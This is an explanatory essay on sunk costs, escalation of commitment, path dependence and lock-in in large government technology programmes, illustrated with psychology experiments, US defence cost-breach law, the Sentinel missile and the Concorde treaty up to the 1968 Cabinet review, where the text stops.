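# Sunk costs and abandoned flagship projects in large technology programmes

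## Sunk costs, path dependence and lock-in explained

A sunk cost is money, time or effort already spent that no later decision can recover. In textbook economics, such costs are irrelevant to deciding what to do next. Governments are often accused of ignoring this advice in large technology programmes. A ministry commits itself to an aircraft, a reactor or a particle accelerator, and the work continues even as the bill grows and the original purpose weakens. Some of these programmes are completed at a heavy loss. Others are cancelled, and a few of those return later under a new name.

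Officials may continue a project because they cannot bear to write off what they have spent, which is a failure of judgement. Or the earlier spending may have changed their situation so much that a newcomer with no attachment to the project would also continue. The two cases look alike from outside, and telling them apart requires finding out what the spending produced, such as contracts, jobs, laws, equipment and promises to allies. This is hardest with a flagship project, meaning a large and publicly visible project that a government or organisation treats as the emblem of a programme.

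### The terms

A couple replacing their kitchen have paid an architect a fee they cannot get back. That fee is a sunk cost. If they come to dislike the plans but build them anyway because the fee would otherwise be wasted, they show the sunk-cost effect, the tendency to continue with something because of what one has already spent on it. If the builder then finds that the floor cannot carry the new stone worktop, and the couple respond by ordering more expensive cabinets, that is escalation of commitment, which means putting more into a course of action after evidence that it is failing. The sunk-cost effect is one possible cause of escalation, along with optimism, pride and misreading the evidence.

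The exit cost is what the couple must still pay or lose if they stop, such as the builder's cancellation charge and the cost of making the floor safe. The salvage value is what the remaining items are worth in another use, such as the oven still in its box or the tiles a neighbour will buy.

Path dependence means that earlier choices or events change which later options are available or attractive. Once the pipes run to the north wall, the dishwasher goes there too. Lock-in is the strong form of path dependence, in which leaving the path has become very costly, as when the couple have also moved the gas supply and knocked through a supporting wall. A revival is a later decision to fund a cancelled project again, in whole or in part, often under a new name or purpose. If the couple give up on the kitchen in March and commission a "garden room" with the same sink in October, they have revived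 their project.

### A rule for continuing or stopping

The choice at any moment is between finishing and stopping, and the rule compares what each would bring from now on. Continue if

V − C > S − X

where V is the expected value of the finished project, C the cost still to be paid to finish it, S the salvage value and X the exit cost. Past spending does not appear. Anyone who insists on including it must subtract it from both sides, since the money is equally gone whichever way the decision falls, and it cancels out.

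Suppose a government project will cost £1.2 billion in total and be worth £500 million when finished. The government has already spent £800 million, so £400 million remains to be paid. Cancelling would cost £100 million in penalties, and nothing already built has any other use. The government should finish the project, because finishing now yields a net £100 million (£500 million − £400 million), while stopping loses £100 million.

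The government should also never have started the project, because it would lose 7 (5 − 12), while doing nothing would cost 0. Once the government has spent 8, however, completing the project is the better choice, because the overall loss is then 7 if it finishes and 9 if it stops.

Problems arise when the estimated cost to finish does not fall as the government spends money. For example, the government could spend the 4, learn that the project still needs another 4, and have this happen repeatedly.

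| Spent so far | Estimated cost to finish | Total loss if the estimate holds | Total loss if stopped now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| 12 | 4 | 11 | 13 |
| 16 | 4 | 15 | 17 |
| 20 | 4 | 19 | 21 |
| 24 | 4 | 23 | 25 |

In every row, finishing beats stopping by 2, so a minister who takes the estimate at face value makes a defensible decision each time. By the last row, the best available result is a loss of 23, whereas stopping at the first row would have limited the loss to 9. The loss grows because the estimates are wrong and the minister accepts each new one without considering the earlier errors, not because anyone commits the sunk-cost fallacy.

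Suppose each payment of 4 has only a probability p of completing the job, and a failed attempt leaves the government no closer to finishing. The job then takes 1/p payments on average, so the expected cost to finish, C, is 4/p. With a finished value of 5 and an exit cost of 1, continuing is worthwhile only if C is below 6, which requires p to be above two-thirds. A team that has promised completion three times and missed each time would find that probability hard to defend. Although past spending is irrelevant as a cost, comparing it with past estimates provides some of the best evidence about C.

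### How past spending gets into the rule

Between the first day of the example and the day when 8 had been spent, the balance between finishing and stopping moved from −7 to +2. Eight of those nine points came from having less left to build, and one came from the contracts, which had created an exit cost. Past spending affected the balance by changing the terms of the rule. So a government's decision to continue an expensive project is evidence of a fallacy only if stopping was the better course on the figures available at the time.

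Firms routinely and rationally keep an old machine for as long as running it costs less per unit than buying and running a new one. The economic historian Douglas Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, calls this the most trivial form of path dependence, since it lasts only until the old equipment wears out. Margolis and Liebowitz (1997), in *An Overview of Path Dependence*, also count making commitments, and investing in making them well, as part of rationality.

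In ordinary speech, "sunk costs" means everything an earlier decision leaves behind. The political scientist Paul Pierson objects to that usage in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000). Economists use the term for outlays that should not affect the present choice. The skills, relationships and organisations that people build around an earlier decision are different because they continue to yield benefits, and a rival option would need large new investment to match them. For example, the money spent training a welder for one reactor design is sunk, but the welder's skills are still an asset.

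The promoter of a public project who understands the rule can exploit it by starting fast, signing contracts early and buying equipment with no other use, until the calculation favours completion. The result may also depend on whose costs and benefits are counted. A cancellation payment to a domestic contractor is a full exit cost to the ministry that pays it, but much of it is a transfer within the country. A ministry may therefore have good reason to finish a project that the country would do better to stop.

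### Increasing returns

The rule treats a project in isolation. Technologies also compete, and there an early lead can feed on itself. The economist W. Brian Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, modelled a market in which each technology improves as more people adopt it. In one version every adopter faces the same payoffs, some of which, as Puffert reproduces them, are these:

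| Previous adoptions | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 60 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology A | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 16 | 19 |
| Technology B | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 16 | 22 | 31 |

The first adopter compares 10 with 4 and chooses A. The next finds A slightly better than before and B still at 4, because nobody has used it, so everyone chooses A. Yet after 90 adoptions B would have been worth 31, compared with 19 for A. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, had already concluded that the overall outcome can be inefficient even when each individual choice is rational. This closely resembles the project whose estimate never falls, where individually sound decisions also lead to a poor result.

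When technologies start out evenly matched, chance decides which one prevails. Pierson illustrates this with an urn that holds one red ball and one black. Someone draws a ball, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats until the urn is full. The proportion of red settles in every trial, but at a different level each time. The first few draws largely determine that level, and late draws barely change it. A subsidy for a struggling technology likewise has far more effect early than late.

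Arthur named four conditions that produce increasing returns. High fixed costs favour staying with one option, because the cost per use falls as use grows. Learning makes a technology better or cheaper with use. Coordination effects make it more valuable to each user as others join, particularly where it depends on shared infrastructure. Adaptive expectations lead people to back whichever option they think will win, which helps it to win.

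Nuclear power is the most relevant case for state programmes. Most of the world's power reactors are light water reactors, which use ordinary water as coolant. *Nuclear Power Reactors*, by the economist Robin Cowan (1990), describes light water as dominating the market despite being considered inferior to other technologies, and attributes this largely to early adoption and heavy development. The United States Navy had wanted the design for submarines. In the first years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors had seemed more likely to dominate, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water*. Each water-cooled plant then gave suppliers, operators and regulators more experience, which made the next one easier to order.

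It is harder to say how much was lost. Understanding Society's *Technology lock-in accidents* (2018) says that light water blocked alternatives "both safer and more economical", but the history does not easily support that claim. Britain ran gas-cooled reactors for decades and Canada ran heavy-water ones, but neither design gathered nearly as much operating experience as light water. Any comparison is therefore between a technology that many countries refined and others that had less chance to improve or to show their faults. Cowan makes a strong case for why light water won, but a weaker one for what the world would have had instead.

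### From markets to politics

Pierson argued that politics is even more prone to self-reinforcing processes than markets are. He uses "path dependence" only for these processes, in which each step makes another in the same direction more likely. He acknowledges that an earlier event may also matter by provoking a reaction in the opposite direction. A humiliating cancellation can have this effect, so the wider sense of the term is also useful for the history of projects.

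Arthur's conditions apply fairly well to government agencies. A new agency is expensive to set up. Its staff learn a particular way of working, and suppliers, universities and foreign partners plan around it. Local politicians defend it partly because they expect it to survive. Pierson adds a mechanism that markets lack. People in authority can change the rules in their own favour, so a small advantage in power grows over time.

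He then asks why political mistakes are so hard to undo. Competitors rarely drive a poor public body out of business. Public performance has no measure as plain as a price, so people learn slowly from failure. Politicians also focus on the short term. In 1981 David Stockman, President Reagan's budget director, refused to spend political capital on the long-term finances of the American pension system, which he called "some other guy's problem". By the same logic, a minister has an obvious motive to continue a failing project, because cancelling it brings embarrassment and penalties now, while the savings go to a successor. Finally, political institutions are often deliberately made hard to change. People who fear that their opponents will take office write rules that bind those opponents and themselves.

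Pierson cites the sociologist Theda Skocpol's study of 58 American voluntary associations as evidence of persistence. Each had at some time enrolled at least one per cent of the population (half that for single-sex groups), and 26 were still above the threshold when she counted. Her count shows that large organisations last, but it doesn't explain why. An association may survive simply because members still want what it offers. Governments can also force a change that no market would coordinate. Pierson gives the example of Britain's move to metric measures, but he thinks such cases are modest because the main obstacle there was getting everybody to switch at once and switching costs were fairly low.

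### Was the error avoidable?

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), the economists Liebowitz and Margolis objected that writers on lock-in had conflated three claims of very different strength. The early choice of light-water reactors can illustrate all three. It was first-degree path dependence if it had lasting effects but did no harm, because the alternatives were no better. It was second-degree if it proved worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known this when the first reactors were ordered. Such a choice is regrettable and costly to reverse, but it was not a mistake given what people knew. It was third-degree if the error was avoidable, because somebody knew or could have found out that another path was better, and there was a feasible way to take it.

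They accept that the first two kinds of path dependence are widespread but doubt that the third is common in markets. Anyone who foresees that technology B will eventually be worth more than A can profit from that knowledge. B's owner, for example, can sell below cost to early adopters and recover the money once B has overtaken A. A can still win only if someone knows enough to see the error but fails to act on it, and ordinary buyers look no further than their next payoff. If organising a switch would cost more than it would gain, staying with the existing technology is efficient, even if it looks clumsy.

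Paul David, the economic historian who had made the typewriter keyboard the best-known example of lock-in, thought the critics' argument circular. In *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, David (1999) argued that they infer that markets have not failed from the premise that markets would have corrected any failure. He also asked why the burden of proof should fall only on those who doubt that the existing outcome is close to the best. Puffert conceded more to the critics in his reply. He said that most of the cases that interest historians involve poor foresight and could not have been remedied at the time, but that they still explain why the world looks as it does.

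For government projects, the stronger answer is that the market's remedies are missing. A rival cannot buy a failing ministry programme cheaply and turn it round, and, as Pierson observes, nobody can patent a better institution and collect the gains. *Path Dependence* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1998) confines its finding of no empirical support to private markets and adds that less is known about other settings. Their distinction applies to politics better than their optimism does. Under it, a critic of any flagship project must show what officials knew when they decided and which alternative was open to them.

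### Entrapment and the Collingridge dilemma

Increasing returns require many adopters, but a government can become locked in to a single plant even without increasing returns. William Walker explains how in *Entrapment in large technology systems* (2000). Large technologies are so risky that nobody will invest until others have committed themselves. Customers and builders therefore sign contracts, producers and financiers create organisations, and politicians give undertakings. These commitments then create inertia, and an inferior technology can survive long after its sponsors should have dropped it. Walker describes institutions held to a technology in this way as entrapped. He based his account on THORP, a British plant for reprocessing used nuclear fuel.

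A village that wants a new hall faces the same problem on a small scale. The bank will not lend until the committee has signed a contract with a builder and groups have promised to rent rooms. If half the groups later fold, the committee still has the loan and the contract, and its chairman has already told everyone that the hall will open in June.

Walker thought the trap was harder to escape where producers and the state are close, because neither the market nor democratic scrutiny then works properly. The historian Thomas Hughes used the term "technological momentum" for the tendency of large systems to keep moving in their first direction. Simon Fraser University's *Momentum* attributes part of this tendency to organisational culture, because early technical choices shape how people in the organisation think, and they stop exploring alternatives.

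David Collingridge described a related difficulty in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but don't know enough about its effects to know what to change. By the time they do, industry and daily life depend on it, so changing it is hard. Parents deciding whether to give a child a phone face the same dilemma. They can only guess at its effects before buying it, and by the time they have seen them, the child needs the phone to keep up with friends. In the decision rule, V and C are guesses while X is small and become reliable as X grows.

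Collingridge favoured decisions that are easy to correct, and Walker also asked for more attention to reversibility. In practice that might mean building in stages, testing a prototype before signing for the full plant, or writing a break clause into the contract. But a supplier who knows that the customer may leave will charge more or invest less, and on Walker's own argument some projects would never begin without firm promises. Governments sometimes want to be bound for that reason. How much reversibility to buy therefore depends on its price, and deciding this costs least before the first large contract is signed.

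### What a cancelled project leaves behind

Cancellation ends the spending on a project without restoring the position from which it began. What remains alters the next decision, often for a different project:

- Hardware: half-built structures, prototypes, tools and spare parts. These have salvage value if another project can use them, and they tempt planners to design the next project around what is in the warehouse.
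- Sites, including land, tunnels, buildings, power connections and planning permissions. A good site makes a successor cheaper. A contaminated one needs guarding and cleaning for as long as the contamination lasts.
- Staff. Their knowledge may be the most valuable thing the project produced, and it disperses quickly once people find other work. While they remain together they are also a constituency for starting again.
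- Contracts, which may oblige the government to pay for work it no longer wants, or give suppliers grounds to sue.
- Legal duties under statutes, licences and treaties. A law passed to support a project stays in force until somebody repeals it, and a duty to deal with waste does not lapse because the plant that made it has closed.
- Reputations: those of the ministers who cancelled, of the agency that overran, and of the country as a partner. Foreign governments that lost money may demand stricter terms next time, including terms that make withdrawal harder.

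Some of what a cancelled project leaves behind lasts longer than the rest. A government that reverses a cancellation within a few months may find the team, site and suppliers still in place, so the cost to finish is close to what it was before the cancellation. After ten years, it may still have the land and the legal duties, but it must train new engineers, and the old cost estimates will be of little use in predicting the price.

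## What experiments and project records show about sunk costs

In an experiment, researchers can give two groups of people the same prospects but different past spending, then see whether they choose differently. Historical cases never allow such a clean comparison. Psychologists have run these experiments since the 1970s and have good evidence that past spending influences many people's choices. They know less about why, and even less about how strongly it affects a ministry that has to honour contracts and answer to voters.

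### Staw's investment task

In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, Staw (1976) had 240 business students play an executive making investment decisions. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025), which adapts the task, describes how it worked. The executive first gives $10 million of research money to one of a company's two divisions. Five years later, the executive learns how that division has done and splits another $20 million between the two. Some students made the first decision themselves and wrote their names on each page of the case materials, while others inherited the decision from a predecessor. Students gave the original division the most money when they had chosen it themselves and it had done badly.

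Staw's result is the classic evidence for escalation of commitment. It is weaker evidence for the sunk-cost effect, because Staw varied who had spent the $10 million and how the spending had turned out, but not the amount spent.

Attempts to repeat this famous experiment have not consistently reproduced its result. *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, 2021) found no escalation among 365 participants, who put more money into the more promising projects. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, a catalogue of replications, lists that failure and a mixed result from 2022. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), whose researchers registered their plans in advance, found partial support.

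Barkett and colleagues gave the task to o4-mini, a language model made by OpenAI. After bad results, it put an average of $4.65 million of the $20 million into a division it had chosen itself, compared with $5.18 million into one chosen by a predecessor, the reverse of what Staw's students had done. In another version, the model played a veteran executive with a reputation at risk, a divorce under way and stock options tied to the failing division. It gave that division an average of 69 per cent of the new money. The stock options alone would give a human executive a reason to do the same, regardless of any feelings about the earlier investment.

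If responsibility drives escalation, an organisation can reduce escalation by giving the second decision to somebody new. Dunegan, Barton and Duchon tested this idea in a working organisation and found conditional support (*An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions for the Management*). Bank loans are a harder test because the money is real. McNamara, Moon and Bromiley (2002) reported that closer monitoring and a change of decision maker both reduced escalation in bank lending (*Banking on Commitment*). But when the bank intervened, some lenders resisted classifying a borrower as riskier and then committed more to that borrower.

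### Theatre tickets and an unwanted aircraft

Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, tested the effect of past spending by randomly charging the first 60 people who bought season tickets at Ohio University's theatre one of three prices: the full $15, $13 or $8. They excluded six people who had bought as couples. Over the first five plays, people who had paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, compared with 3.32 and 3.29 in the two discount groups. Over the last five plays, the groups did not differ significantly.

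This is the best-known field evidence for the effect, and it is fairly thin. Each group had fewer than 20 people. The result passed the usual threshold for significance only because the researchers tested for a difference in the direction they had predicted, rather than in either direction. The larger discount also had no more effect than the small one, which is odd if attendance depends on the amount paid.

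The most quoted experiment in "The Psychology of Sunk Cost" asked students to imagine being president of an airline company that was spending $10 million to develop a plane conventional radar could not detect. The project was 90 per cent complete when another firm began selling a faster, more economical plane that radar also could not detect. Other students considered starting such a project from nothing, and some judged the choice for a company that was not theirs.

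| Whose company | State of the project | Still to pay | Would pay it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own | 90% complete | $1 million | 41 of 48 (85%) |
| Own | Not started | $1 million | 10 of 60 (17%) |
| Own | Not started | $10 million | 10 of 60 (17%) |
| Another's | 90% complete | $1 million | 37 of 58 (64%) |
| Another's | Not started | $1 million | 2 of 37 (5%) |

Past spending may not explain all of the gap between 85 and 17 per cent. A student might reasonably doubt that $1 million could buy a whole aircraft when the other version of the story put the cost at $10 million. Arkes and Blumer therefore raised the price of the new project to $10 million, which made the planes comparable but meant paying ten times as much to get one. No two versions keep both the plane and the remaining cost the same.

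Finishing may not have been a mistake. Students told about the part-built plane put its chance of financial success at 41 per cent on average, and those told about the new proposal put it at 34 per cent. At 34 per cent, paying $1 million is a good bet if success would bring in more than about $3 million. The story includes no figure for that income, so students who chose to finish did not necessarily break the rule for continuing or stopping. The difference between the two estimates is better evidence of a mistake, because the earlier spending had done nothing to improve the plane's prospects. Arkes and Blumer could not tell whether the higher estimate led people to continue or people adopted it to justify continuing.

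They also asked students to choose between two ski trips booked for the same weekend, one that had cost $100 and one that had cost $50 but promised to be more enjoyable. Of 61 students, 33 chose the $100 trip. When other students had supposedly won the trips free on the radio, a similar proportion, 44 of 86, chose the one worth $100. Some students may have taken the higher price as a sign of a better holiday. In a later round, about a third of 181 students chose the more expensive trip, and having studied economics made no difference.

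Arkes and Blumer thought that people honour sunk costs because they do not want to appear wasteful, a motive that can also stop them spending when they should. In another of their scenarios, a printing company could buy a bankrupt competitor's excellent press for $10,000. When the company had just bought new lorries, 49 of 64 students chose to buy the press. When it had just bought a new press, only 43 of 81 did, though the second-hand machine offered the same proportional improvement. An agency with a new rocket or computer may be similarly reluctant to accept a better one. Forty years later, Zhu and Feldman, in *Revisiting the Psychology of Waste*, repeated three of Arkes's later studies of waste with 659 people and confirmed two of them.

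### What held up

The sunk-cost effect appears clearly across 98 effect sizes pooled from different experiments, but its size depends on the type of decision. When people decide whether to use something they have already bought, such as a theatre ticket, the price influences them less as time passes, which fits the second half of the Ohio season. The decisions that matter for large programmes, about whether to put more money into an unfinished project, follow a different pattern.

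In those decisions, nearness to completion is hard to separate from past spending. The aircraft was 90 per cent built and 90 per cent paid for. Later researchers varied the two separately, and some found that nearness to completion affected people's decisions while the money spent had little or no effect. Under the decision rule, being nearly finished is often a good reason to continue, but it can mislead people who treat finishing as a goal in its own right.

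The evidence for personal responsibility as a cause of sunk cost effects is weaker than its reputation suggests. Replications of Staw have had mixed results, and Arkes and Blumer found that responsibility mattered in the aircraft story but not in the ski-trip story. *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) reviewed more than 35 years of research and found many other proposed causes but little systematic work comparing them. It is also not settled whether people honour lost money more than lost time. Chambers (2023), in *Mixed evidence for the hypothesis that sunk cost effects are weaker*, described the evidence from a recent replication as mixed.

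In an experiment with real rewards, Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020, *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*) had people work to earn a lottery ticket and then offered to exchange it for one that was plainly better. Most people accepted, but 23 per cent kept the worse ticket. About a third of the effect came from people's general tendency to overvalue what they own.

### When past spending is a good reason

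The economists Preston McAfee, Hugo Mialon and Sue Mialon argued in 2010 that people who respond to sunk costs are often behaving sensibly, for reasons of information, reputation and limited budgets.

Past effort can help predict how much more is needed. Someone who has waited 20 minutes for a bus that runs every half hour should expect it sooner than someone who has just arrived, so having waited is a reason to keep waiting. Arkes and Blumer accepted that such waiting can be rational. But if the drivers are on strike, a long wait is a reason to leave. A project that has already missed several completion dates may be more like waiting for a bus during a strike.

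A reputation for finishing projects can also be valuable, because suppliers are wary of a customer who may leave. In preregistered experiments, observers entrusted 29 per cent more money to people who had stuck with a failing course of action. This trust was partly justified, as people who stuck with one later returned 15 per cent more money than those who had cut back. But a government known for finishing everything gives its contractors little reason to control costs, so its projects may become more expensive.

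The third reason is that money spent on one project is no longer available for another. Suppose a laboratory has £10 million and spends £8 million on a telescope that needs £2 million more. A better design would cost £6 million to build from scratch. The laboratory could have afforded it at the beginning, but with £2 million left it can only finish the first telescope or have none. Debt can have a similar effect, because a firm that borrowed to build a plant must still repay the loan. *Appendix C Actors and Processes*, a review of research on cost overruns, describes how this can push the firm into further investment to make the plant profitable.

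These arguments explain why a sensible person might care about past spending, but they do not show that any particular minister cared about it for those reasons. They also explain the theatre tickets less well, since a random $2 discount gave buyers no information about the plays and barely changed what they could afford.

### Why project records rarely settle the matter

In 1981 Senator Denton defended the Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway, an American canal project, by saying that stopping after spending $1.1 billion would be an "unconscionable mishandling of taxpayers' dollars". This is a clear appeal to sunk cost, though Arkes and Blumer, who quote him, acknowledge that he may have had other motives. A speech like this shows which argument a politician expects to persuade people, but it is poor evidence of what persuaded the politician, who may care more about jobs in his state.

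A company that stays in a project because leaving would be expensive can also appear to be influenced by sunk costs. In *Knee deep in the big muddy*, Drummond (2015) gives the example of the consulting firm Accenture, which faced possible penalties of about £1 billion, later reduced to about £650 million, when it left an electronic health records project in England. If Accenture had stayed, an outside observer could easily have blamed sunk costs, even though the exit cost would have been reason enough to stay.

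The people in charge of a project sometimes expect a large overrun. *Appendix C Actors and Processes* describes how the head of the Frövifors paper company deliberately gave his board a low estimate for a new mill so that it would approve a feasibility study. When the overrun emerged, the chief executive of ASSI reportedly said that he had expected twice as much. Continuing a project that costs what its leaders privately expected is not escalation, even if it looks that way against the published budget.

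There are two possible explanations for the decision to keep one phase of Britain's High Speed 2 railway and cancel another. In 2012, the first phase, from London to the West Midlands, was estimated to cost £20.5 billion in 2019 prices. By June 2024 the estimate was £54 billion to £66 billion in the same prices, according to the Office for Value for Money's *Value for money study*, a British government review of very large projects. Ministers continued with that phase but cancelled the second in 2023, after £2.3 billion had been spent on it. They kept the phase on which more had been spent, as the sunk-cost effect would predict. But more of that phase had also been built, so following the decision rule might have led to the same choice.

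In 1993, Jerry Ross and Barry Staw published a detailed field study of the Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island, New York. The Long Island Lighting Company first expected the plant to cost about $75 million but eventually spent more than $5 billion on it, and it never entered commercial service. Ross and Staw traced more than two decades of decisions. They argued that expected profit mattered at the start, managers' need to justify themselves came later, and by the end the company's survival was tied to the plant.

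Such a study is useful because it puts events in order. Self-justification is a more plausible explanation if managers began defending the plant only after bad news arrived, and less plausible if they had already signed the decisive contracts by then. But the study could not compare the Long Island company with one that had the same plant, regulators and prospects but had not yet spent any money. The company also had a financial motive to continue, even without any bias, since a utility could hope to charge customers for a working plant, while its shareholders might have to bear the cost of an abandoned one.

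### A law that presumes cancellation

American defence law attacks the problem by requiring someone to make a fresh case for any programme whose costs have grown too much. The rule takes its name from Senator Sam Nunn and Representative Dave McCurdy, who introduced it in the early 1980s. For a major weapons programme it now works as follows:

1. The Pentagon sets a baseline for the cost of each unit, such as one aircraft or missile. If it later approves a new baseline, it must still keep the original for comparison.
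2. If unit cost grows by at least 15 per cent over the current baseline, or 30 per cent over the original, the programme is in "significant" breach and the military service responsible must notify Congress.
3. At 25 per cent over the current baseline, or 50 per cent over the original, the breach is "critical". The defence secretary must investigate the cause, and the law presumes that the programme will end.
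4. The secretary can save it by certifying to Congress that it is essential to national security, that no cheaper alternative would meet the need, that the new cost estimate is reasonable, that the programme deserves priority over those that will lose money to it, and that its management can control costs.
5. A programme that survives must be restructured and must win a new approval for its current stage.

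Without the original baseline, officials could hide each overrun by adopting a new estimate. The presumption of termination, which Congress added in 2009, also makes continuing a programme an active choice. Drummond describes an experiment in which people who had to actively choose to stay in a losing game became less trapped than those who stayed by default.

Breaches are common but rarely lead to termination. The US Government Accountability Office counted 74 breaches by 47 programmes between 1997 and 2009. Programmes that the Pentagon ended after breaches include the Navy Area missile defence system in 2001, the Armed Reconnaissance Helicopter in 2008 and the Ground Mobile Radio in 2011.

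The low number of terminations does not prove the sunk-cost effect, because not every breach is critical and some programmes that have overrun are still worth finishing. The certification test also favours survival for reasons unrelated to past spending. It checks whether something cheaper would meet the military need, but nobody has to show that the need is worth the new price. The department that must justify the programme is also the one that wanted it in the first place.

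The Sentinel missile, which is meant to replace the ageing Minuteman III, is the most notable recent case. The Air Force reported a critical cost breach in January 2024. That July the Pentagon certified the programme at an estimated $140.9 billion, 81 per cent above the 2020 estimate. Most of the increase came from launch sites and command centres. The Pentagon withdrew the programme's development approval and ordered a restructuring, which officials expected to take 18 to 24 months.

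Sunk cost is a weak explanation for the survival of the Sentinel missile programme. Production had not begun in 2024, so most of the money was still unspent and the Pentagon could have saved it by cancelling. Commitment to keeping land-based nuclear missiles is a better explanation. Opponents of Sentinel would make a stronger case by questioning that commitment, or the claim that no cheaper option would work, than by accusing officials of continuing because of past spending.

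### Reading a single case

The experiments make it reasonable to suspect the sunk-cost effect when a government persists with a failing project. They don't show how likely the effect is in a given case, because nobody has measured how often ministries make this error when stopping is clearly better. A historian who wants more than a suspicion needs evidence from the case itself.

Private papers are better evidence of sunk-cost reasoning than speeches. If officials told each other that they must finish because of what they had spent, and mentioned neither penalties nor what remained to be paid, the case that sunk costs influenced them is fairly strong. If a new minister with no stake in the project looks at the same figures and cancels it, the predecessor's attachment is a plausible reason that it had continued, although the new minister may also have different politics. If several successors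 all continue the project, contracts or continuing benefits are more likely to be the reason.

Drummond warns of the opposite mistake, in which people sometimes abandon a worthwhile project simply because its budget has run out. An exhausted budget doesn't show whether the remaining work is worth paying for. In two experiments with innovation managers, Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester found that dropping a promising project too early affected commitment to the next one differently from persisting with a bad one. The lesson officials take from a cancelled programme can therefore influence its successor, even if that lesson is wrong.

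## Concorde and the treaty that had no exit clause

Concorde was a supersonic airliner that Britain and France began developing together in 1962. Only their own national airlines ever bought it, and it became the standard example of throwing good money after bad. Much of the British Cabinet's paperwork on the project is now public, so readers can compare that reputation with what ministers and officials told one another in private. *Concorde* (Owen, 2002) reproduces several of the papers alongside the recollections of ministers, officials and engineers who met in London in 1998.

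### The 1962 treaty

In 1959 a committee of engineers from government and industry recommended that Britain build a supersonic airliner. They expected development to cost £75 million to £95 million and estimated a market of 150 to 500 aircraft. By November 1962, when the Cabinet considered a joint aircraft with France, the estimated development cost was £150 million to £170 million, and officials expected to sell "substantially less than 170". Britain was expected to pay about £85 million by 1970.

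R. A. Butler, the deputy prime minister, told the Cabinet that the case for the aircraft could not rest on normal expectations of an economic return. The manufacturers wanted public money to cover nearly all the work before production. BOAC, the state airline meant to fly the aircraft, would have preferred to wait. The arguments in favour were that Britain might otherwise drop out of the market for large airliners, that the project would bring prestige, and that it would draw the European aircraft industries together. Sir Peter Baldwin, who was in the Cabinet Secretariat, remembered Harold Macmillan, the prime minister, settling the matter by refusing to let General de Gaulle build the aircraft alone. Past spending hardly affected the decision, because Britain had paid for little more than research and design studies.

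The commitment grew as officials drafted it. In July 1962 the draft agreement covered only further studies, with a Treasury limit of £50,000. By early November it covered the design of an aircraft, and on 29 November the two governments signed a treaty covering both design and production. Its seven short articles divided the work, spending and sales income equally. The treaty set no limit on cost and had no break clause, as a minister later confirmed in Parliament (Hansard, 1973).

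The omission seems to have been deliberate. Christopher Benjamin, a ministry official, asked Peter Thorneycroft, who had negotiated most of the agreement, about the missing clause. Thorneycroft replied that nobody could begin something so large with France by assuming that they would stop. Eileen Denza, a Foreign Office lawyer, heard from colleagues that the British had wanted to prevent the French from backing out. Aubrey Jones, who had first proposed the partnership to France in 1959, also hoped that the Treasury would find a joint project harder to cancel. Before Britain had spent much on the aircraft, these ministers had already made withdrawal harder.

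### The attempt to leave in 1964

The Labour government that took office in October 1964 inherited a large balance-of-payments deficit and wanted to cut "prestige projects". Within ten days it announced that it had asked France to re-examine Concorde urgently. Roy Jenkins, the new Minister of Aviation, learned only the day before the Cabinet met that senior colleagues had already decided to cancel. Ministers then discovered that they were dealing with a full international treaty and not a commercial agreement, according to Johnman and Lynch (2002), in *A Treaty too Far?*

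The government's law officers advised that France could sue at the International Court in The Hague, that Britain would lose, and that damages might reach about £200 million, a figure Denza had researched. Under the precedents, Britain would have to compensate France for losses caused by its withdrawal, so it would pay half the bill while France took all the credit. The exit cost therefore rose with the expected cost of the aircraft. The treaty set no compensation, as Jenkins told Parliament (Hansard, 1964), so the £200 million was a forecast of what a court would award.

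In January 1965 Jenkins announced that Britain would honour the treaty. Britain had spent only about £40 million by the middle of 1966, so the damages ministers feared were at least five times what it had spent when they made the decision. That makes sunk cost a weak explanation. Jenkins recalled worrying about the £200 million in damages, the indignity of losing in court and the harm to relations with Europe. He also expected opponents to bring up the £200 million whenever the government refused to pay for something. The aircraft industry mattered too. The government was preparing to cancel the TSR-2 bomber, and *When Missions Fail* (Kelsey, 2023) reports from the archives that Jenkins warned the Cabinet that the British Aircraft Corporation could not survive the loss of both aircraft.

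It is unclear whether France would have sued. Jenkins later heard strong but unconfirmed hints that the French government had been about to give in. Handel Davies, who knew the French officials well, was sure that they intended to go to court. M. J. Michell, an official who worked on Concorde from 1969, gathered many years later that France's lawyers had expected to lose. If so, Britain stayed in the project to avoid a liability that it probably did not have. But ministers had only their own lawyers' firm advice to go on.

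### The reviews of 1966 to 1969

The cost to finish kept rising, partly because every design change affected the rest of the aircraft. Nick Gardner, who prepared the government's cost estimates, described one such chain. The aircraft became heavier and needed a larger wheel, which no longer fitted inside the wing. Engineers added a bulge to the wing, which increased air resistance, so the aircraft had to carry more fuel. The extra fuel required a stronger, heavier structure, which needed an even larger wheel.

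In June 1966 Sir Burke Trend, the Cabinet Secretary, told the prime minister, Harold Wilson, that Britain's share of development could reach £250 million, of which about £40 million had already been spent. At best, sales would bring back £30 million to £35 million. Yet withdrawing might cost nearly as much as continuing. In 1967 Peter Champion, an analyst at the British Aircraft Corporation, used records from other projects to forecast large increases in weight and cost. His managing director told him to tear up the paper but later accepted the analysis. Champion's forecast proved slightly too optimistic.

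By January 1968 the Cabinet was comparing three courses. Ministers put the saving from cancellation at about £200 million, which was therefore the cost of carrying on. The costs to Britain from that point, in millions of pounds, were roughly these:

| Course | Work on the aircraft | Damages to France | Charges owed to British firms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finish | 200 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Leave at once | 0 | up to 200 | 50 | up to 250 |
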